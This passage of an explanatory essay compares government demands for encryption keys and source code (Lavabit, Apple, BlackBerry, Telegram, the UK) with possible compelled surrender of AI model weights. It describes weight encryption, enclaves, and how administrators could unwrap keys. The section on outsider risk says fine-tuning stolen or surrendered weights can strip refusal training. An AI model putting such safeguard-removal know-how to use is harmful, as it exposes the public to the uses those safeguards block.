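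Replacing a compromised signing key would also be harder than replacing Lavabit's keys. The public key used to check the first stage of an iPhone's startup is built permanently into the chip, so Apple can't change it on phones it has already sold.

### Footnote nine

The government raised the possibility of taking Apple's source code and "private electronic signature" in the ninth footnote of its March 10 brief. It wrote that the FBI couldn't modify the phone's software itself without them. It said it had not demanded them because it thought Apple would find this "less palatable", but that handing them over might be an alternative "that requires less labor by Apple programmers" if Apple preferred. The footnote then cited the Fourth Circuit's decision in Lavabit's case.

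Levison objected in a Facebook post, quoted by WIRED, that the citation "insinuates a precedent unsupported by the appellate court's ruling". The government's footnote had described the decision as affirming sanctions on a company for disobeying an order that included producing its private key. Levison's complaint was fair because the description, though accurate, left out that the court upheld the sanctions because Lavabit had forfeited its main argument. A judge who read only the footnote would probably have thought that the court had approved the demand for the key.

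The citation had another weakness, which Levison doesn't mention in the part of his post that WIRED quoted. Even if the Fourth Circuit had ruled that the pen/trap statute covers encryption keys, the ruling would not have helped the FBI much with Farook's phone. The All Writs Act has no technical assistance clause like the one in the pen/trap statute, so the government would have had to show that taking Apple's signing key was necessary and not unreasonably burdensome.

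The footnote also undermined the rest of the government's brief. On the first page, the government assured Pym that her order would not give it a universal "master key". Two pages after the footnote, it argued that Apple could keep the new software safe because Apple already protected its source code and signature. The government called these "the keys to the kingdom" and said it had not requested them. If Apple had taken up the suggestion in the footnote, the FBI would have held the same source code and signature that the government was relying on Apple to protect.

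Opinions differed on how serious the threat was. A person close to the government told Reuters that the Justice Department did not intend to press the point. Lavabit's trial lawyer, Jesse Binnall, told Reuters that the appeals court's procedural ruling would carry little weight elsewhere, and that companies would fight even harder over source code than over a traffic key. Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *Will Apple Go the Way of Lavabit?*, took the threat more seriously and thought the government's logic led to a demand for both. By then, Levison had filed a brief supporting Apple.

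### Apple's answer

Apple responded to the threat in a footnote of its own on March 15. It said the suggestion had "catastrophic security implications" and showed that the government either misunderstood the technology or was recklessly disregarding the risks. Apple didn't explain why a court would lack the power to order the surrender.

Some of Apple's arguments against Pym's order would also have applied to a demand for the key. Apple argued that Congress had deliberately exempted companies like it from the 1994 wiretapping law, CALEA, and had since declined to extend the law, so courts shouldn't use the All Writs Act to fill the gap. It quoted Louis Freeh, the FBI director in 1994, who told Congress that the law only required companies to hand over the bits as they had them, and that if the bits were encrypted, "that is my problem". Apple also argued that it was too far removed from the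 crime, since it didn't own the phone and had no existing way to get at the data.

Apple's most persuasive argument was that nobody had ever used the All Writs Act to make a company create new software that weakened its own products. That argument would not have worked against a demand for Apple's source code and signing key, which already existed. Handing them over takes far less work than writing an operating system, but does far more damage. If courts measure burden mainly by employees' time, as the government wanted, the more dangerous demand seems less burdensome. Lavabit had the same problem, since copying its keys to a disc took minutes.

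### The New York refusal

A magistrate judge in New York had rejected that way of measuring burden ten days before the government filed its footnote. The case concerned Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine investigation, whose iPhone ran the older iOS 7. Apple could unlock such phones without writing a new operating system and had done so for the government at least 70 times. Apple had also supplied the technical language for the proposed order.

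But Magistrate Judge James Orenstein would not sign the order without hearing from Apple first. He invited the company to address the law as well as the practical difficulties, and it opposed the request. In February 2016, he refused to make Apple help (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*).

Orenstein's first reason was that the All Writs Act doesn't authorize everything that Congress has failed to forbid. Congress had considered but not passed legislation that would have given the government what it wanted. Orenstein thought a court that granted the order anyway would be making law.

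He also found that all three *New York Telephone* factors favored Apple. On burden, he accepted that unlocking one old phone took little work. But a dozen similar requests were pending, some much more demanding, and he thought a court should consider the total. He also counted burdens other than money and time. Apple had chosen to promise its customers privacy, and he considered forcing it to abandon that choice a burden even if it lost no sales.

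The government had argued that only the direct cost of complying mattered. Orenstein tested this by asking whether a court could use the All Writs Act to make a drug company that objected to the death penalty supply lethal injection drugs. The government answered that this would depend on the facts. Orenstein took the lack of a better answer as a sign that the argument had no limit.

On necessity, he pointed out that the government had contradicted itself. It said it couldn't unlock Feng's phone without Apple, but in another case a few months earlier, it had told a court in the same district that it had technology to get past an iPhone's passcode. It later explained that the tool worked on some devices and might destroy Feng's data.

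Much of this reasoning would have helped Lavabit. Orenstein would probably have counted Levison's promise to his customers as a burden and asked whether the government needed the keys when Levison had offered to log the data. But Orenstein was interpreting the All Writs Act, and the pen/trap statute leaves a judge less discretion. He was also a magistrate judge, so no other court has to follow his decision.

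The government appealed to a district judge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, someone gave the government Feng's passcode in April 2016, and the judge denied the application as moot.

### How the San Bernardino dispute ended

The dispute over Farook's phone ended in much the same way. On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone, according to Choi's (2017) case summary. A week later, the US Justice Department reported in *Government's Status Report* (2016) that the FBI had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple's help. The next day, Pym (2016) withdrew the order in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* and denied both sides' motions as moot.

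Apple said the case "should never have been brought", Courthouse News reported. The US attorney, Eileen Decker, said the government had ended the litigation solely because a third party had helped unlock the phone, according to DW.

The National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) notes that the courts never resolved whether the All Writs Act allows such orders, and concludes that the government's power to compel product changes has practical limits. That conclusion seems too generous to Apple. The government stopped because it found another way into the phone, and nobody knows how Pym or a higher court would have ruled if it hadn't.

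### Reports of other US demands

Lavabit is the best-documented American case, but journalists have reported others.

In July 2013, while Lavabit's dispute was still secret, CNET's *Feds Put Heat on Web Firms for Master Encryption Keys* reported that the government was demanding TLS keys from internet companies. Its main source, an unnamed person who had responded to such attempts, said large companies had resisted on the grounds that the demands went beyond the law. The source worried that smaller companies might not resist: "I believe the government is beating up on the little guys." Someone familiar with the requests said the government had tried using subpoenas in some cases.

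On the record, Google said it had never handed over keys but wouldn't say whether anyone had asked. Microsoft also wouldn't say whether it had been asked, but said it didn't hand over keys and couldn't see a circumstance in which it would. Facebook said it had received no such requests from any government. Apple, Yahoo, AOL, Verizon, AT&T and several others didn't respond to questions about whether they would surrender keys.

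CNET's report became more credible that October, when Lavabit's unsealed court file showed that prosecutors had been demanding the company's keys, partly by subpoena, in the same month the report came out. But the file confirmed only one demand. The claim that large companies received demands and successfully resisted them still rests on unnamed sources.

The reports about source code are weaker. In March 2016, a week after footnote nine, the technology site ZDNet reported that the government had demanded source code from companies to find security flaws it could use for surveillance. Techdirt's *US Government Has Apparently Demanded, And Obtained, Tech Companies' Source Code* (2016) recounted that ZDNet relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the demands. That person said the government had made the demands in sealed civil cases and through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance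 Court, a secret court that approves surveillance for national security, and that companies were losing "most of the time".

But Reuters had reported a few days earlier that several people who had argued before the secret court, or knew some of its cases, said they knew of no demand for source code. Both reports could be true, because a lawyer in one secret case wouldn't necessarily know about another.

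ZDNet also reported that a Justice Department spokesperson had acknowledged past demands for both source code and private encryption keys, in a passage the security expert Schneier quoted in *Companies Handing Source Code Over to Governments*. The demands for keys were already public because of Lavabit. The acknowledgment about source code was new, and is the best evidence that such demands happened. But the spokesperson gave no company, date, law or result, so the statement doesn't support the claim that companies usually lost.

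Company denials don't settle the matter either. Cisco told ZDNet that it had not handed and would not hand source code "to any customers, especially governments". IBM pointed to a 2014 statement that it did not provide source code or keys to governments "for the purpose of accessing client data", and did not comment on other purposes. ZDNet also wrote that the security company Kaspersky had found signs that the National Security Agency had the source code of several hard drive makers. The agency denied this. If it did have the code, it could have obtained it without a court order, for example by stealing it.

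EFF later sued the Justice Department to find out whether the secret court had ever ordered companies to provide technical assistance such as decryption. EFF cited the press reports on source code as a reason to think so, which suggests it had no stronger evidence at the time.

Fortune (2016) reported that Yahoo had carried out a court-ordered search of its users' email with a program attached to the core of its mail servers' operating system. Yahoo presumably kept its encryption keys. Three former employees said that attaching the program there made it hard to detect and its purpose hard to work out. The details again come from unnamed people.

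### BlackBerry's global key

The Canadian police had a master key that could unlock the messages of far more people than Lavabit's could. BlackBerry, a phone maker based in Ontario, loaded the same encryption key onto its consumer phones during manufacturing. The key scrambled the messages the phones sent directly to each other. Business customers could set up their own keys, but most ordinary users relied on the shared one.

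In April 2016, Motherboard and VICE News published court documents from the prosecution of several men over a Mafia killing in Quebec. The documents showed that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had intercepted and decrypted about a million BlackBerry messages during an investigation that began in 2010. The judge recorded that both sides accepted that the police had the correct global key.

The police had court authorization to intercept the messages, but the public documents don't show whether a court ordered BlackBerry to provide the key, the company volunteered it, or the police obtained it another way. The defense wanted the details, but prosecutors fought for about two years to keep them secret. The defendants then pleaded guilty, so the issue never reached a higher court. John Chen, BlackBerry's chief executive, said the company had followed its principles on lawful access and that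 its business server wasn't involved.

There's no evidence that the Canadian police read the messages of people outside their investigations. But BlackBerry users didn't learn about the key for years, and unlike Levison, BlackBerry didn't close its service to warn them.

### Telegram and *Podchasov v. Russia*

Russian law requires messaging services that register with the state to store users' messages for up to six months and give the security services whatever they need to decrypt them. In July 2017, the Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered Telegram, a messaging company based outside Russia, under this law to provide information that would let it decrypt the messages of people using six phone numbers, who it said were suspected of terrorism.

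Telegram refused. It said that the six users had turned on "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption. The keys to a secret chat exist only on the users' own devices, so Telegram had nothing to hand over and would have had to build a backdoor that weakened the encryption for everyone. (Telegram's ordinary chats don't work this way, and the company can decrypt them.)

A Russian court fined Telegram 800,000 roubles, then about $14,000. In March 2018, Russia's Supreme Court rejected the company's challenge to the FSB's rules on obtaining keys. According to press reports of the hearing, the FSB argued that taking keys doesn't violate anyone's privacy, because it would still need a court order to read a particular person's messages. American prosecutors had made a similar argument to Judge Hilton about Lavabit's other users.

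In April 2018, a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block Telegram. The block worked badly because Telegram kept moving to new IP addresses. The regulator tried to keep up by blocking millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which disrupted unrelated websites. Many Russians kept using the app, and the regulator lifted the ban in June 2020. There is no public sign that Telegram had surrendered any keys.

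Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in Russia, had also challenged the FSB's order. The Russian courts said the order didn't affect him, since he wasn't one of the six users it targeted. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for him in *Podchasov v. Russia* in February 2024.

The court accepted that the order affected Podchasov even though the FSB had not named him. It reasoned that decrypting secret chats for six people appeared to require weakening the encryption for all users, and that criminals could exploit the weakness too. It also noted that investigators had other ways to get evidence. It therefore found that a law requiring a provider to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate to its aims and violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

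This ruling is the closest any major court has come to addressing whether a government may compromise everyone's security to reach a few people, a question the Fourth Circuit avoided. It doesn't answer that question for Lavabit, because the European court considered a provider that had no key, while Lavabit had one and could have used it to collect one user's data without exposing anyone else. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it had little practical effect in Russia, which had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organization, in 2022.

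### The UK's orders to Apple

British law lets officials demand encryption keys, and refusing can bring up to five years in prison in national security cases. In January 2025, the British government instead secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to provide data when the government asks for it. Press reports based on unnamed sources said the notice covered encrypted iCloud backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple's strongest protection for those backups, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys on users' devices, so demanding Apple's keys would not have unlocked them.

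Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK in February 2025 and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April, the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October, the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new notice, this time limited to British users' data.

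### Did size, money or location change the outcome?

| Case | What the government wanted | Legal basis | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, US, 2016 | Software for one phone; source code and signing key only suggested | All Writs Act | Apple refused; the FBI got in without it | Court records |
| Large US internet firms, by 2013 | TLS keys | Subpoenas in some cases | Firms reportedly resisted | Mostly unnamed sources |
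| US technology firms, by 2016 | Source code | Sealed cases and secret-court orders, reportedly | Firms reportedly lost "most of the time" | One unnamed source; the government confirmed only that demands had occurred |
| BlackBerry, Canada, from 2010 | Global message key | Unknown | The police had the key | Court records, except for how the police got it |
| Telegram, Russia, 2017 | Means to decrypt six users' messages | Statute on messaging services | Telegram refused; a fine and a two-year block | Court records |
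| Apple, UK, 2025 | Access to encrypted backups | Technical capability notice | Apple withdrew the feature for new UK users and sued | Tribunal ruling confirms the case; details from unnamed sources |

Apple got a better hearing than Lavabit because it had more money. Pym's order gave Apple five business days to object, whereas Hilton gave Lavabit about 24 hours to produce its keys. Apple also argued in public with the support of dozens of technology companies, while Levison's case was under seal. According to WIRED, Levison had approached a lawyer who later represented Apple, but Levison couldn't afford the fees.

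It is less clear that money changed the result. Apple had complied with at least 70 earlier requests before it won in New York, partly because Orenstein insisted on hearing its legal arguments. In California, it benefited because someone else was able to unlock the phone. Yahoo was also large and rich, but it apparently complied. If CNET's source was right, size did protect some companies from having to surrender their TLS keys, but we can't compare how often large and small companies gave in because some cases are secret.

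Location mattered more for Telegram, because Russian courts could fine the company and block its app but couldn't easily force managers outside the country to do anything. Levison lived in Texas, so Hilton could fine him and could have jailed him if he had kept refusing. A government can still shut a foreign company out of its market. The block did Telegram little harm because it was so ineffective, but a smaller service might not have survived it. Apple was also a foreign company in Britain, but it had stores, staff and millions of customers there, and it withdrew a security feature instead of leaving.

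System design probably made the biggest difference. Lavabit and BlackBerry each had a key that opened many users' messages, and the police obtained both. Telegram had no such key for secret chats, and Apple had none for Farook's passcode or for its most strongly encrypted backups, so governments had to ask for new software or a weaker product. A company can fight that kind of demand for months while the data stays locked, but a copied key works immediately and nobody can take it back.

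## What would the same demand reach at an AI developer?

A company that trains AI models and runs them for customers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has more to surrender than Lavabit did. A government could demand the keys that protect users' traffic, which are the kind of keys Lavabit handed over. It could also demand the conversations the company has stored, the keys that encrypt the model's weights, or the weights themselves.

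| Demand | What the holder gets | What else the holder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic keys (TLS) | The ability to impersonate the service and read prompts and responses as they pass | Control of a point on the network between the users and the service |
| Stored conversations | The chosen users' past prompts and responses | Nothing |
| Weight-encryption key | The ability to decrypt a stored copy of the model | The encrypted file, and then everything in the row below |
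| Weights | The model, to run, study or retrain | The model's architecture, enough suitable chips, and people who can run them |

### Conversations are easier to get than keys

An investigator interested in one user would rarely seek an AI developer's TLS keys. The FBI needed Lavabit's because the company kept no record of who wrote to whom, so agents had to intercept the data in transit. Most AI developers store conversations in a form they can read and can look up an account when a warrant arrives.

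*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's data. An undercover Homeland Security agent was chatting with the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The government then got a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information about whoever had entered those prompts, including the person's other conversations, name, address and payment details. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The law firm Winston & Strawn identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the federal court in Maine.

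OpenAI searched its own records and sent the government the result, without surrendering any keys. Levison had offered to do roughly the same for the FBI.

The Stored Communications Act also fits this kind of demand much better than it fitted Lavabit's TLS keys. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and responses are the "contents" of electronic communications, which the government needs a warrant to get. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, and they have counted search queries as contents. The agent's affidavit in the Maine case cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

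Users have had little success in stopping such warrants so far. In June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash one for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, according to Best Lawyers. The defendant had objected that the search would include privileged material prepared for the defense. The judge didn't rule on that objection but left the defendant free to claim privilege over specific items later. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in 2026 that whether the Fourth Amendment protects conversations with chatbots is an open question. Best Lawyers argues that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about location data held by Google, weakens the government's claim that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system.

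The number of demands is growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data of all kinds in the second half of 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for content alone and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 requests for the first half of 2026, including 146 for content. Anthropic reported only two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. These reports count requests for user data, so a demand for keys or weights might not appear in them.

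A demand for conversations could still include innocent users. The Maine warrant sought one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a given prompt. Investigators have already made similar demands of Google, asking for everyone who searched for a phrase or was near a certain place. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received, and the company eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. OpenAI's policy requires a request to unambiguously identify the accounts it covers, but it's unclear whether the company would go to court to defend that requirement.

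The providers of a few services can't read what their users write. The AI developer Cohere says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that the product decrypts prompts and responses only inside a sealed part of the hardware, and that Cohere never has access to them. OpenAI plans to offer something similar. The blog post *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* quotes the company's security chief as saying that future encryption would make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". If such services become common, investigators will have more reason to ask for keys.

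### How developers encrypt stored weights

Developers rarely disclose exactly how they protect their weights, but published designs describe a common method called envelope encryption, which uses two keys. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* guide gives these steps:

1. The owner of the file generates a random data key.
2. The owner encrypts the file with the data key.
3. A key management service encrypts the data key with a second key. Engineers call this "wrapping" the data key.
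4. The owner stores the encrypted file and the wrapped data key.

The second key never leaves the service, which may be a cloud company's or may run on the owner's own hardware.

To see how the two keys work together, suppose the weights are 729 and the data key is 563. The developer adds them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum, and gets 282. The second key is 819, and adding it to the data key in the same way gives 372. The developer stores 282 and 372, neither of which reveals the weights. To open the file, the service subtracts 819 from 372, digit by digit, to recover the data key, 563. The developer's program then subtracts 563 from 282 in the same way to recover the weights, 729.

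The data key in this example is as long as the file, but a real cipher stretches a short key into a stream of digits as long as needed. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on chips outside data centers, gives each model its own random 256-bit key and encrypts the weights this way.

The second key is useful because the key service would struggle to encrypt the weights directly. Google's accepts at most 64 kibibytes (65,536 bytes) per request, so a file of a trillion bytes would take more than 15 million requests, while a data key fits in one. The arrangement also lets a company guard a single key that protects the data keys to many files.

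A developer might therefore be unable to obey an order for "the key" if that meant the second key. But this would not protect the weights for long. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that a key service replaces "knowing the key" with "having authorization". A court could order the developer to give investigators that authorization, or to have the service unwrap the data key and give them the unwrapped key.

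The paper describes how easily an intruder with an administrator's cloud account could do this. The intruder would find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them, and give themselves permission to use it "with a simple policy edit". An administrator acting under a court order could take the same steps. Princeton CITP made this point about Lavabit when it called a court order an insider attack. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers a system for running encrypted models, says the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the service that releases the keys.

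A hardware security module like the one Lavabit installed in 2017 would have the same limitation if a developer used it to protect its weights. It would stop anyone from copying the second key, but the developer could still use it to unwrap the data key, which is enough to decrypt the file.

### Why the weights are readable while the model runs

An AI model produces its output by multiplying numbers that represent the input by its weights, billions of times. The chip needs the true values to do this. If a weight is 7 and the input is 3, the product should be 21, but a chip that used the encrypted digit from the example, 2, would get 6. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it is not yet practical for models at this scale.

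The server therefore decrypts the weights before using them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the server loads them once, when the service starts, into the memory of its GPUs (the chips that do the calculations). They stay there in readable form until the service stops, which may be millions of requests later.

Confidential computing runs the model inside an enclave, an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot access. Before the enclave gets the data key, it has to prove which program it is running by presenting an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a system in which the model stays encrypted until the machine passes this check.

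Current GPUs do not keep a model's weights "encrypted at all time", the aim described in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). According to Jain and colleagues, the hardware controls access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every use would be too slow. They also report that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times and that most AI services run without it.

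Encryption would not stop most developers from complying with an order for the weights. They have staff who can authorize decryption, and they may already have an unencrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if a developer finishes training a model outside an enclave, an unencrypted copy exists before the developer prepares the model for confidential use.

Their paper also describes a stricter design, for models with dangerous capabilities, in which even the developer can't access the weights. The enclave generates the key, which never leaves it, and the developer either trains the model inside an enclave or destroys the readable copies afterwards. Like Telegram with its secret chats, a company that did this would have no key to surrender. A government would have to demand a new program that would release the weights. But developers need a way to update the software in their enclaves,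 and a court could presumably order whoever approves the updates to approve that program.

The same enclaves can protect conversations. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. It says nobody could use a subpoena to get user queries from these services. A government could still issue one, but the provider would have nothing readable to hand over.

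Confidential computing systems also have a master key. The hardware signs its attestations with a private key, and someone who obtained the key at the root of that system could forge an attestation that a fake enclave was genuine. A key service that accepted the forgery would release the data key, and users' devices would send their prompts to the fake enclave. The root key is the closest equivalent to Lavabit's keys, but the chip maker or cloud company controls it, so a government that wanted it might bypass the AI developer.

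### A terabyte of weights and 32 bytes of key

The largest models in mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Nearly all of these are weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would transfer it in about 2.2 hours, and a 10-gigabit connection would take about 13 minutes. A model with three trillion weights at two bytes each would take up 6 terabytes and need about 13 hours on the slower connection.

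Thieves would struggle to get a file this size out of the company's network without anyone noticing, but a developer under a court order could copy the weights to a drive and hand it over.

The data key is only 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, a common notation for keys. The government counted 2,560 characters in Lavabit's printout. Someone could read the data key out over the telephone, so printing it in tiny type would not delay an investigator much.

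But the key is useless without the encrypted file, and the file can't be decrypted without the key because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. A government that demanded only the key would need to have the file already or get it from someone else. The most likely source is a cloud company, because many developers rent storage and chips from one. In the most convenient arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the cloud company also runs the key service. They list a compromised cloud provider as a threat to this arrangement, so a government might be able to get the weights by ordering the provider to hand them over, without the developer's help.

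To run the model, someone who has the weights also needs chips and the architecture, which specifies the order and layout of the calculations. If the developer withheld the architecture, a skilled team could probably reconstruct it, since Jain and colleagues warn that attackers can infer the structure of an unprotected model from the raw contents of a GPU's memory. Just loading a terabyte of weights would take 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a national government can easily afford.

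### How far does the comparison with Lavabit hold?

Nobody appears to have published an argument that applies the Lavabit case to model weights, so the comparison is an inference. The closest is an article by the law firm Jones Walker, which compares Anthropic's position with Apple's dispute with the FBI and with the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan for encryption that US investigators could unlock. The article concerns whether a government can make a company weaken its product's protections, not whether it can make the company hand over the product. The closest official step toward requiring a handover is still the Justice Department's footnote, reprinted by Fortune, which cited Lavabit while suggesting that Apple could surrender its source code and signing key.

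The biggest difference from Lavabit is why the government would want the weights. The FBI wanted Lavabit's keys only to get one user's data, so Levison could offer to get the data another way. Whether an AI developer could offer an alternative to its weights depends on the government's purpose. If officials want to know what a model told a suspect, the stored conversation is better evidence than the weights. If they want to know whether the model can help someone build a weapon, they can test it on the developer's servers. But if they want to change the model and run it without the company's consent, they need the weights.

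Some governments may want that. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government needs models it can fine-tune (train further) on classified data, on isolated networks, "with no vendor in the loop". The paper recommends models whose weights are already public, not compelled surrender. But a government that accepted its reasoning and thought the best model was a private one would not be satisfied with an offer like Levison's.

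Like Lavabit's keys, a weight-encryption key is a means of access, but to the model rather than to any user's data. If the government already has the encrypted file, demanding the key amounts to demanding the weights.

Lavabit's comparison with the secret formula for Coca-Cola suits model weights very well, though it didn't work for TLS keys. Jain and colleagues write that for many AI companies the trained model is the entire product, and that anyone who copies it can reuse, fine-tune or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. Surrendering the weights would take a developer a few hours of work and could cost the company most of its value.

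The damage would also be harder to undo. Lavabit could protect future traffic by replacing its keys. If an AI developer re-encrypted its weights under a new key, a copy already decrypted would still work, and nobody could recall it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service, which would record the decryption but not what happened to the copy later. A copied model loses some value as developers release better ones.

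Of Lavabit's objections, the one about its 400,000 other users applies least well to a demand for a model's weights. The weights are not a record of users' conversations, and although a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text, reading someone's mail with a TLS key is far more direct. A demand for the weights of one named model would also be quite specific, so the developer would have a weaker argument than Lavabit did that the demand resembled a general warrant.

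The risk to outsiders comes from what the model can do. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen prompts and responses on the developer's servers, and these would not come with the weights. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of that training are in the weights, but whoever has the weights can remove much of them by fine-tuning. Anthropic has said at various times that it keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the usual refusals, for internal use, and a broadly worded order could cover those versions.

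A government might have good reasons to want a model without refusals, such as studying malware, and it could add its own safeguards. But it would also have to keep its copy secure. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that if a powerful model's weights were leaked or stolen, the government's ability to respond to an emergency could suffer badly. Surrendering the weights would create another copy that could be stolen, and a stolen copy could harm people who aren't the developer's customers.

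## Which legal powers could force an AI developer to hand over weights?

The laws that the FBI used against Lavabit would do little to help a government obtain a model's weights. An AI developer can help agents record who is communicating with whom, as a pen/trap order requires, without handing over its weights. The Stored Communications Act covers users' communications and information about subscribers, and weights are neither. Lavabit's TLS keys were also a poor fit for that act, but they could at least decrypt data that agents had permission to collect.

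Prosecutors can use ordinary search warrants and grand jury subpoenas to obtain more than communications, but only to investigate crimes. Weights are occasionally evidence of a crime. If an engineer took a model to a rival company, prosecutors would want to compare the two companies' weights. If a developer had knowingly trained a model on child sexual abuse images, the model might help prove it. A subpoena for weights would probably hold up in such a case. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects to a subpoena as irrelevant must show no reasonable possibility that the material will help the grand jury.

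But these powers get prosecutors a copy of the weights to examine. Courts don't allow officials to use a grand jury for anything other than investigating crime, so officials who wanted to run the model for the military would need a law about supplying the government. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA).

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out how it might apply to AI in February 2026, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the government's power to compel companies, under Title I, from its power to gather information, under Title VII.

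The part of Title I that the government uses routinely is the priority order, which moves a government purchase ahead of a company's other business. Nobody seriously disputes this power, but for an AI developer it would only mean serving the Pentagon's requests first, with the same model that everyone else can buy.

Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company able to carry it out, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper this way. It has hardly used allocation since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Courts have barely tested these broader powers.

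Title VII is much milder. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and to disclose who held the weights and how the weights were protected. The order did not require developers to hand the weights over, and President Trump has since revoked it. Title VII also lets the government inspect a company's records and property to administer the act or study an industry, so it might support an official test of a model on the developer's premises. It would be a stretch to use it to take away a copy of the model and run it.

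### Are weights an existing product?

Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government demands. The first issue is whether the Defense Production Act can make a company supply something it doesn't currently make. Some federal agencies have said that it can. Baker objects that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that, and it didn't. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has also become skeptical of claims to vast power that rest on ambiguous wording. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", unless the department directs otherwise.

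The other issue is whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein considered two demands the Pentagon might make of Anthropic. One was for Claude, Anthropic's model, without the contract terms that restricted how the military could use it. The government could call this the same product on different terms, since the weights would be identical. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favored the government in this argument.

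The other demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions. Rozenshtein thought a retrained model looked much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but it was unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

Rozenshtein doesn't consider a demand for weights, which falls between these two cases. The weights already exist, so the developer wouldn't have to create anything. But a company that sells access to a model usually doesn't sell its weights. The Commerce Department's default rule would let such a company reject an order for them. The department could override the rule, and a court would then have to decide whether the act itself allows the demand.

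The developer's existing business would matter a lot. Anthropic had already supplied models for use on military systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its role was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, after which Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. An order for another model on those terms would require something Anthropic already supplies. Giving government engineers weights they can open and retrain is a bigger step, but the government would say that this too was only a change of terms.

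The act's definitions help the government somewhat, because "materials" includes products and related technical information, and "services" includes delivery as well as development. The word "allocate" helps it less, because allocating copper means dividing a limited supply, whereas copying a model's weights takes nothing from the developer's other customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute ties those findings to controlling a material's general distribution to civilians, so the government would probably argue that it doesn't need them to obtain a single copy for the military.

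If the government had the weights, officials could retrain the model themselves, an advantage that Rozenshtein's article doesn't mention. They would no longer have to argue that the act lets them order a new product, or that they can make a company's staff build a model the company objects to. The Justice Department's footnote in the Apple case suggested a similar approach.

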